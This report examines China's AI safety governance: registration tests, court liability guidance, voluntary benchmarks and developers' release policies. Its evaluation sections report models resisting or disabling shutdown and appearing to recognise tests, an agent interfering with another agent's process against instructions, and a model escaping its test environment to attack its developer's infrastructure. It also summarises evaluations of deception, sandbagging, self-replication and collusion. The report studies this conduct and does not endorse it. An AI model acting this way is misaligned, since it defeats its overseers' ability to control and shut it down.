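After launch, the start-up has to handle complaints, monitor for attacks on the service and employ enough monitoring staff for its size. Under the standard's assessment guidance, it updates its list of banned keywords weekly and its question banks monthly. It also suspends users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets companies set their own. After a major update, the start-up assesses the model again, but in-house.

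### What the 31 risks are

The two documents sort the risks into the same five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and other prohibited content | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
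| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to someone's health | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern prohibited content and discrimination. The company chooses the subjects of the rest.

The test questions that a chatbot is expected to answer must include some on China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses every question about China will fail. The developer therefore needs a model that discusses these subjects acceptably. The 90% pass mark also applies to the model's direct output, before any filter removes bad answers. This makes the test more useful for open-weight models, which users can run without the filter.

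The pass mark applies to the average across all risks, which makes it a poor safeguard against rare but severe harm. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with 50 questions would account for about 25 of a random sample of 1,000. A model could fail all of them and still pass comfortably. That may be tolerable if the questions test for regional stereotypes, but not if they test for instructions on spreading a pathogen.

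### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

TC260-003 mentions catastrophic dangers. Its general provisions tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to models that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. However, TC260 set no test questions or pass mark for this advice, so a company could complete the whole testing procedure without acting on it.

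The 2025 standard, issued in April, has no equivalent passage. Five months later, TC260's second governance framework included a detailed warning about AI and weapons knowledge. Officials may have left the passage out of the standard only because a vague duty fits badly in a document that sets out how to check each item. Even so, catastrophic risk was becoming more prominent in China's advisory documents while it disappeared from the standard companies use to register.

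Some of the 31 risks overlap with dangerous uses. A company could include a question about bomb-making under "promotion of terrorism or extremism" or under harm to another person's health, but no rule requires it to. It is also much easier to check whether a model refuses a blunt request than to find out how far it could help a determined user. On cyberattacks, the standard covers hidden backdoors in the model and malicious inputs to the service. These checks protect the chatbot from attackers but do not measure whether attackers could use it against others. The standard has no test for loss of control.

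Linghan Zhang, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, appears on the drafting lists of both documents. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang said that China's rules for the most advanced models do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". On this point, Chinese regulation relies on developers' own judgment, much as the American system does.

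### What escapes registration

The final Interim Measures are narrower than the CAC's April 2023 draft. They apply only to services for the public, so research, internal use and products for businesses fall outside them. A company can use an unregistered model to write its own code or run its own experiments, however capable the model is. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in January 2024 that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, while regulators had approved only about 40. Many of the others may never have needed approval, so the CAC did not necessarily reject them.

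Research is subject to ethics review, which Zhang described in 2024 as undeveloped, decentralised and heavily dependent on institutions policing themselves. The government has since issued new measures on ethics review for AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* interprets them as turning ethics into a service that organisations can buy, with the aim of promoting development as well as managing risk.

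Developers who release a model's weights without running a public service also do not appear to need to register. The standards define a provider as someone who offers a service through a chat window, a programming interface or similar means, and posting weights for download does not fit that definition. These developers still have a commercial reason to register, because Chinese companies that want to build public chatbots on the model need it to be registered. That reason does not apply if the intended users are abroad or are businesses running the model privately.

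Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China cannot adequately assess the risks of open-source models or track where they spread. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports their proposal for a permanent assessment centre that would place models in three tiers by capability and spread. They do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly. Chinese laboratory leaders said the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), although press reports suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models.

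### Why the state might go easy on AI companies

Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI rules look stricter than they are because the state has too much at stake in the industry. The government sets AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, notably facial recognition. Zhang thinks these roles leave it with little commitment to strict regulation. American chip controls and China's economic slump in 2023 weakened that commitment further.

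Zhang's best evidence is the change between the April 2023 draft of the Measures and the final version in July. The draft would have made companies guarantee that generated content was true and accurate, and given them three months to retrain a model that produced illegal content. The final version requires companies only to take appropriate steps on accuracy. It also drops the retraining deadline and the draft's ban on profiling users. Zhang reads these changes as a deliberate signal to investors, officials and judges that growth came first.

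The CAC applied the rules in a way that fits this account. Eleven companies had approval two weeks after the Measures took effect. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office, without waiting for a licence. When she wrote in early 2024, no Chinese AI company had been held liable under the new rules for an AI-related infringement.

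Although Zhang describes the state as lenient in some respects, she identifies fear of losing control over public discussion as its main reason for regulating AI at all. This fits the tests well, since half of the 31 risks concern prohibited content or discrimination. She warns that officials may promote AI without adequate precautions, then intervene forcefully only after an accident has caused damage that is hard to reverse. She cites China's handling of Covid-19 and its property market as precedents.

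The state's several roles cannot fully explain its leniency. China's government was also investing in and buying from technology companies during its 2020–2022 crackdown, which wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. By 2023, the economy and the rivalry with Washington had changed. Zhang includes both in her account, but the leniency could therefore end when conditions change, even if the state keeps all its investments.

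Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped write the 2025 standard, which also fits her account. They know the technology, and companies help draft rules in Europe too, but a standard written partly by the companies that must meet it is unlikely to require much that they cannot already do.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have been less lenient since Zhang wrote, at least on social harms. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling rules and new sector-specific rules. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. A University of Cologne law blog calls these the first national regulation of their kind. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* that they took effect in July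 and ban designs that foster addiction. Mills also reports that 796 generative AI services had completed national filing by February 2026, so registration has become routine without keeping many products off the market.

Officials were less strict with AI agents. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings. TC260 drafted a guide to using the agent safely. These bodies acted within weeks, AI Safety in China reports, but mainly offered advice on managing the risk.

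*Progressive AI regulation* (Linghan Zhang, 2026) explains this pattern differently, presenting China's approach as a series of quick, targeted responses to problems that have begun to cause real social concern. On this view, regulators are waiting for evidence, and the state's financial interests have little influence on their decisions. The companion rules fit both explanations, because the state has no obvious stake in AI companions. A costly restriction on AI that the government funds or buys would better test Angela Huyue Zhang's theory.

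The choice between the two matters less for catastrophic risk. Responding to problems once they become visible works for harms that start small and recur, such as emotional dependence or unlabelled videos, but it works badly if the first clear case is an epidemic.

### The Supreme People's Court on liability

China's highest court issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, in 24 provisions. The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the guidance makes ordinary fault liability the default. A person harmed by an AI system generally has to prove that the developer, provider or user was at fault. Courts can make the defendant disprove fault, or impose liability regardless of fault, only where a statute says so.

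The court said that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. This supports Angela Huyue Zhang's claim that courts would follow the government's growth policy. The court's annual report in March 2026 also supports it. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that the court's president told the legislature that judges had allowed a "margin for error" in innovation. The fault rule itself is weaker evidence, because fault is already the general rule in China's Civil Code.

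The guidance does not always favour developers. A provider may be liable if it fails to act promptly after receiving proper notice that content violates someone's personal rights. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement may have to produce its training records. The court also left open whether AI-generated works can have copyright, although a Beijing court had recognised it in 2023 in a ruling that Zhang cites as helping the industry.

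The guidance deals mainly with deepfakes, privacy and similar disputes, but it could eventually affect how developers handle severe risks. In deciding fault, judges are to consider what risks a company could foresee and what it did to prevent them. A developer that tested only for the 31 registration risks might argue that it had met the national standard. But after Framework 3.0, it would have trouble arguing that an agent escaping its restrictions was unforeseeable.

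### Voluntary tests

Government-backed institutes have started to cover some of what registration leaves out. In February 2026, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, along with separate tests for agents. AI Safety in China calls it the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark so far, but notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new list. The first results of the year were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents produced little harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

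CAICT's tests can find problems. In its July 2025 tests of 15 coding models, it rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. It also found that one Chinese reasoning model released that year produced 200% more harmful output when testers tried to induce it. But companies choose whether to enter the tests, and a high-risk rating does not by itself stop a launch. ChinAI points out that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so customers cannot use them to avoid the riskiest models, and developers with poor results face little public pressure to fix the problems.

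The industry ministry is building another benchmark through its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which also helped draft the 2025 standard. In July 2026 the centre said that existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It plans to use automated stress tests, human oversight and attempts to get around models' safeguards, which would make the benchmark harder to pass than a fixed list of questions. However, the announced scope is 31 risks in five categories, apparently the same ones companies already test for when they register.

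## What Chinese developers test, publish and release

Chinese AI companies publish safety results for very few of their models, and rarely by launch day. Private founders and shareholders run the leading companies, so the lack of published results is not simply a government decision. In December 2026, two of these companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, announced limits on their own releases that go beyond what CAC registration requires.

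### Who owns the developers and who can direct them

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company and sets its ambitions. DeepSeek took its first outside money, more than $7 billion, in June 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that Liang put in a controlling share, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top backers. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors that the goal was AGI, which Chinese state plans do not emphasise.

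DeepSeek first raised substantial state money in its second funding round that October, which was worth 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. State investors supplied about 27% of the round, compared with 2% of the first, according to a summary of that report by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* confirms from business registration records that the two telecoms companies invested. State investors supplied about 19% of the money across both rounds.

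The other leading developers are not state-owned enterprises either. Alibaba is a listed company, Moonshot is a start-up that Alibaba has backed, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also began as a start-up.

The government influences these companies less through shareholdings than through permissions and favours. The CAC can veto launches, and officials can offer money and access. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) mentions an $8.2 billion state fund for AI investment and an invitation from Premier Li Qiang to Liang to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. These are effective ways to influence a company, but they leave decisions about testing and disclosure largely to its managers.

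On 16 October 2026, the government also published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

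The commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim, but the exemption covers the models that are hardest to control. Once a developer has posted a model's weights, officials would treat the technology as public and stop restricting it, although anyone in the world could by then be running the model. The simplified licence might matter more, because if the ministry decides that posting new weights counts as an export, it would see some open-weight models before release, which registration does not ensure.

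### SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has produced the broadest measure of what Chinese companies disclose. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings. SemiAnalysis counted only published safety results that it could match to a specific model, not general assurances that a company tests its products. It found such results for 31 models (3.6%), but only nine models (1.1%) had them at or before launch. Another 813 had no safety disclosure at all.

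The timing of publication matters most for open-weight models, because a worrying result published after release comes too late to affect copies people have already downloaded.

The count measures only what companies publish, and they may test privately. Some certainly do, because registration requires testing, but the registration tests provide little evidence about whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

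Counting releases also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, so a company that issues dozens of small models will score badly even if it documents its most capable one thoroughly. The period begins in 2021, before developers anywhere did much dangerous-capability testing. The figures cover only Chinese companies, so they cannot show on their own that disclosure in China is unusually low.

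### DeepSeek from R1 to V4.1

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. Singer noted at the time that users could easily get around the safeguards of an earlier, weaker DeepSeek model, which had reportedly given one user a recipe for methamphetamine. The company released V3.2 that December, again with open weights, and said it came close to the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested V3.2 for safety before release. DeepSeek had published nothing like the safety evidence that the leading companies had.

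DeepSeek publishes a general explanation of how it trains its models, which it says is meant to protect users' "right to know" and reduce misuse. This can help customers understand the product, but it does not show what a malicious user could do with a particular model.

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, supplied some of the missing evidence with 34 evaluations of agents powered by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls the group's report an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group. V4.1 Flash did better than the earlier V4 systems in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When testers explicitly told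 it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In another, longer task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it.

The drop from 39% to 2% is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the model was trying to finish its task and would usually obey a clear order. But an operator has to think of giving that order, and the memory test shows that an order is not always enough. Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its behaviour in normal use could be better or worse.

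About a month later, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported a similar problem. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's safety filters on, and 40% with them off. The higher figure is the relevant one for open weights, because users can run them without the filters.

### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, roughly a week after Concordia AI's evaluation, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new risk policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will now approve online services and open weights separately, so it can approve a model for one and not the other. Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will remove the outer safety filters and test the model in all four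 areas.

DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers in each area by comparing it with other companies' models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews describe the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
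| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines, written internal records, and the committee's approval |

The red lines draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. DeepSeek says it will not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

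Comparing models with each other lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. The argument for it, which is reasonable up to a point, is that a new model adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one. But if another company published a model that gave substantial help with designing a pathogen, DeepSeek's next model could be almost as helpful and still count as L1 for biological risk, so it would not have to go through the red-line analysis or the committee. It might also reach people who could not use the other company's model, because it was cheaper to run or easier to adapt.

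In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for Yicai, Liu Xiaojie (2026) points out that DeepSeek's policy usefully distinguishes models that can deceive people from models that also tend to do so. However, the policy's tiers rank models by ability, while the shutdown tests by Fangcun and Concordia AI mainly measured tendency. A model could be worse than its rivals at copying or improving itself and still resist shutdown more often. The policy will catch this only if DeepSeek's basic assessment gives significant weight to how a model behaves.

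DeepSeek's promises about oversight are mixed. It says the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of the teams that manage releases. But its ethics committee of at least seven members includes people from management, product and operations. Outside experts may attend when DeepSeek thinks it necessary. The company relies on expert judgment, not numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of a top-tier model. Future model cards, the documents that accompany a release, will have to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it chose to publish. That is better than nothing, though a statement without results might not have qualified for SemiAnalysis's count.

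Liu Xiaojie doubts whether companies will keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet had time to show whether it will. If the committee delays a model that would otherwise have become the leading open-weight model, that will be evidence that the policy constrains the company.

### MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot

MiniMax has gone further than DeepSeek in one respect, by applying limits to an actual model, the 2.7-trillion-parameter M4, and saying what it found. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that during training and testing M4 broke published cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken before and found numerous serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. Most worryingly, it combined vulnerabilities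 to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, and the company strengthened its systems in response.

MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version of M4 and will provide them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. A cautious American developer might do something similar with a closed model, but the restriction is less secure with open weights, because a skilled user can retrain a downloaded model and may recover the suppressed abilities. Foreign defenders, who run much of the same open-source code, will not get the full version.

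M4's results had a precedent in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. Its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and well below those of the strongest closed American models. Under DeepSeek's scheme, GLM-5.2 would have been rated L2 for cyberattacks and needed a committee's approval before anyone could download it. Z.ai released it before any Chinese company had published such a scheme.

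The evidence on Moonshot is thinner. Ma says only that Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly disclosed new restrictions on misuse of their models. Moonshot acknowledged that its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was not at the frontier. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* infers that the model probably lacked dangerous cyber capabilities and that releasing the weights was therefore sensible. This may be right, but inferring cyber capabilities from general ability is a poor substitute for testing them. DeepSeek ranks each risk separately in its own policy because a model that trails overall can still lead in one dangerous area.

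### What 17 companies promised in December 2024

DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had promised much of this two years earlier, when they signed the AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the work on them, and the ministry's think tank, CAICT, announced them in December 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and to build internal safety organisations. They also made promises on data security and safeguards for open-source projects.

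The text resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Western companies had signed in Seoul that May. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign those. Singer finds similar promises in both documents, sometimes in identical language, but the Chinese version lacks the central idea of the Seoul one, which is that companies set red lines for dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if a model crosses them. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while Beijing was trying to reassure the industry after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Without red lines, a company that found a severe danger in a model could still release it without breaking any specific promise.

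The record on openness is poor. A year after signing the commitments, DeepSeek released V3.2 with no visible safety testing, and SemiAnalysis found almost no published results across the industry. The SemiAnalysis count is only a rough guide to compliance, since it also covers more than three years before the commitments existed. DeepSeek described its ethics committee as newly established in December 2026, which suggests that the company took about two years to set up this part of the internal organisation it had promised.

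Red-teaming is harder to judge because companies can do it without telling anyone. ChinAI notes that CAICT works with the same industry alliance to recruit companies for its safety tests, so the commitments are part of a system that produces some testing. But CAICT's results are mostly anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which signatories took part or did badly.

Singer expected the commitments to have more force than a normal industry pledge. The alliance's earlier pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. No comparable rule on severe risks has followed the new commitments, and until one does, signatories lose little by ignoring them.

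### Why Chinese companies publish so little

One possible reason is that companies rely on the regulator to define what safety requires. After discussions at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Asia Society concluded that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not as a research priority of their own. Registration encourages that attitude, because it requires companies to file test results with officials but doesn't require them to publish the results. Liability law may add to the caution. The official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's guidance calls for more care from developers and providers as AI becomes more autonomous, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). A published test that revealed a danger could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it and was at fault.

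Deference to the regulator is a better explanation for companies that publish little than for those that publish more. MiniMax, DeepSeek and Z.ai all answer to the CAC, yet MiniMax described its model's attacks on its own systems, while the others had published much less of this kind. The CAC's rules may account for the low average level of disclosure, but individual companies evidently have room to publish more.

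Some people in the industry prefer the explanation that developers are short of resources. Several of them told Asia Society that American limits on computing power can undermine safety. Laboratories also spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. A company in that position has good reason to spend its computing power on training.

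Yet scarcity cannot explain why a company fails to run basic tests or to publish the results of tests it has already run, though it may limit the most demanding work, such as long trials with biologists. Fangcun tested V4.1 Flash in three weeks through DeepSeek's public interface, without money, free computing or special access from the company. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion that same month. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all of which are in SemiAnalysis's count, are among the richest technology companies in China.

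The open-weight strategy plausibly matters more. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI traces it to late 2022, when American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT left Chinese companies trying to catch up. Many started by building on Meta's open models. Releasing open weights helps a developer that is behind win users, and it lets outsiders inspect the model, which DeepSeek cites as a benefit. However, a company can come to rely on those outsiders to do its testing. Some researchers also see openness as a safeguard in itself. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu, who thinks everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Someone whose greatest fear is monopoly would see withholding a model as part of the danger.

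This explanation fits the timing of the new policies. While Chinese models were well behind, their developers could argue that the models added little risk. MiniMax and DeepSeek introduced limits once models could attack real systems or came close to the best closed models. However, openness is a reason to test more carefully before release, and it doesn't prevent a company from publishing the results.

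Outside pressure has also been weaker in China. American developers face critical employees, lawsuits and a large community of independent testers, while in China a public assessment like Fangcun's was still unusual in October 2026. Chinese officials have not made criticism of AI development more respectable either. Lee recounts that the Foreign Ministry called the American executives' proposal to slow down "fearmongering".

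The pressure grew that autumn. Fangcun and SemiAnalysis both published in October, Concordia AI reported on DeepSeek's shutdown problem in late November, and DeepSeek announced its policy about a week later. Concordia AI's report is unlikely to have been the sole cause, because a company would probably need more than a week to write such a policy and form a committee. TC260 had also released its third safety framework in September, the draft export controls had appeared in October, and state investors had just bought into DeepSeek on a much larger scale. Official encouragement and public embarrassment came so close together that the timing alone does not show how much each contributed to the policy. The policy's content weakly suggests that the embarrassment mattered, because DeepSeek chose to test its models without guardrails, the condition in which Concordia AI had found the worst behaviour.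 Registration had never required it to run such tests for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

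## Who funds safety research: Shanghai AI Laboratory and its counterparts

The red lines in DeepSeek's risk policy draw on work by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute with no legal power over companies. Public laboratories and universities do much of China's research on catastrophic risk, while in the United States companies and private donors pay for a large share of it. So far, this difference has affected who does the research more than what they study.

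### How the laboratory chose its subjects

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with support from the city government. It studies safety and builds its own models, including the InternLM family. Its director, Zhou Bowen, used to run AI research at the online retailer JD.com and is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Zhou has roles in both Chinese officialdom and international science. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou chairs a new working group on AI safety standards. The vice-chairs come from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state centre that evaluates information technology security, CAICT and the national cybersecurity emergency team. Zhou is also on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of research priorities. The committee's other members include the computer scientists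 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, the safety association of the leading American developers.

The laboratory's research agenda looks more like the international scientists' than the security ministries'. In 2025 it chose to study cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. Political content, a central concern of the CAC's registration tests, is not on the list. The laboratory even used Inspect, testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that its work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in both risks and methods, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

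State backing evidently did not stop the laboratory from studying dangers that the regulator does not test for. Officials may still have discouraged research on other subjects, which a list of published work would not reveal.

### What the framework requires

The laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Any developer can adopt it voluntarily. Developers who use it start from "red lines", which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and work backwards to "yellow lines", which are warning signs that a model could contribute to those outcomes.

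To judge how close a model is to a red line, developers consider three things together: where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can correct mistakes in laboratory procedures is more dangerous if anyone can use it anonymously than if only vetted hospitals can. Developers then place the model in one of three zones.

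- In the green zone, the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and must control who uses the model and how.
- In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

These zones depend on what a model could do in the world, whereas DeepSeek's tiers depend on how it compares with other companies' models. The drawback is that someone has to set the boundaries between zones, often with poor evidence.

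Framework 2.0 followed in July 2026. It has six stages, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026): identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, assigning it to a zone, reducing the risk and governing the whole process. It relies on committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility inside the company. Its safeguards for the yellow zone include checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it. All three fail once a developer publishes the weights, which is how most leading Chinese developers release models.

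### The evaluation of 18 models

Shanghai AI Lab published its first framework along with test results for 18 models, which appear in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Eight of the models were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ten were Western, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Thirteen had open weights. The laboratory chose a mix of large and small models, older and newer versions, and ordinary models and ones that reason before answering. It first measured their general abilities and then tested them in seven risk areas.

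| Risk area | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Break into practice servers; turn a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Find errors in laboratory procedures; answer or refuse questions about hazardous substances | The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
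| Deception and scheming | Stay honest under pressure; avoid deliberately underperforming on tests | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursue the stated goal of a research task without secretly serving another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copy themselves onto other machines without supervision | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
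| Collusion | Work with other AI agents to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. However, the laboratory left out some of the strongest models then available, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and tested smaller models from the same families instead. It also left out its own models. The results are therefore weak evidence about the most dangerous systems of mid-2025, and they soon became outdated. Less than a year and a half later, MiniMax's M4 broke out of its test environment and attacked the company's own infrastructure.

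The laboratory's finding that newer models were getting lower safety scores for cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion has held up better. Developers were not making their models safer in these areas as capabilities improved. The laboratory's guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety and capability should advance at the same rate.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Shanghai AI Lab's update to its evaluation, covers harder cyberattack scenarios, models that persuade other models, and agents that drift into unsafe behaviour as they add to their own memory and tools. The laboratory also tested ways of reducing the risks, which it had mostly left to others in the first edition. But the five risk areas no longer include biological and chemical weapons, although the laboratory had called for closer study of them in the first edition. The omission matters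 because the CAC does not require companies to test for weapons risks either.

### Adapting the framework to open weights

In November 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published a companion to the framework for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge such a model by the worst a well-resourced attacker could make it do after retraining. A developer would therefore have to attack its own model before release and set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous than it would for a closed model.

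Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the available safeguards are weak. Training a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge often only hides it, and researchers have reversed the effects of the best methods by retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the training data works better, since users cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. But an attacker can still supply the missing information later, for instance by letting the model search documents.

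The companion framework adds a fourth consideration, how well society can absorb the harm. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA can tolerate a more capable biology model than one that does not. This is sensible, but weights posted online are also available in the countries with the weakest defences. Tse and colleagues also recommend an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor, so two companies could examine the same model and reach opposite decisions.

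Tse and colleagues' decision to leave out loss of control is harder to defend. They found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. Yet in Concordia AI's own tests the same month, a DeepSeek model resisted shutdown much more often with its safety filters off. One result doesn't settle the question, but it is the kind of evidence they say would lead them to add the risk.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

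The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's official counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of scientists and policy advisers. Its best-known members are Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is closely connected to the association and has promoted it abroad.

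Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and international meetings gave them a chance to raise those concerns. In 2023 several signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. That November, China joined the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Central Committee's call for an AI safety supervision system encouraged them further.

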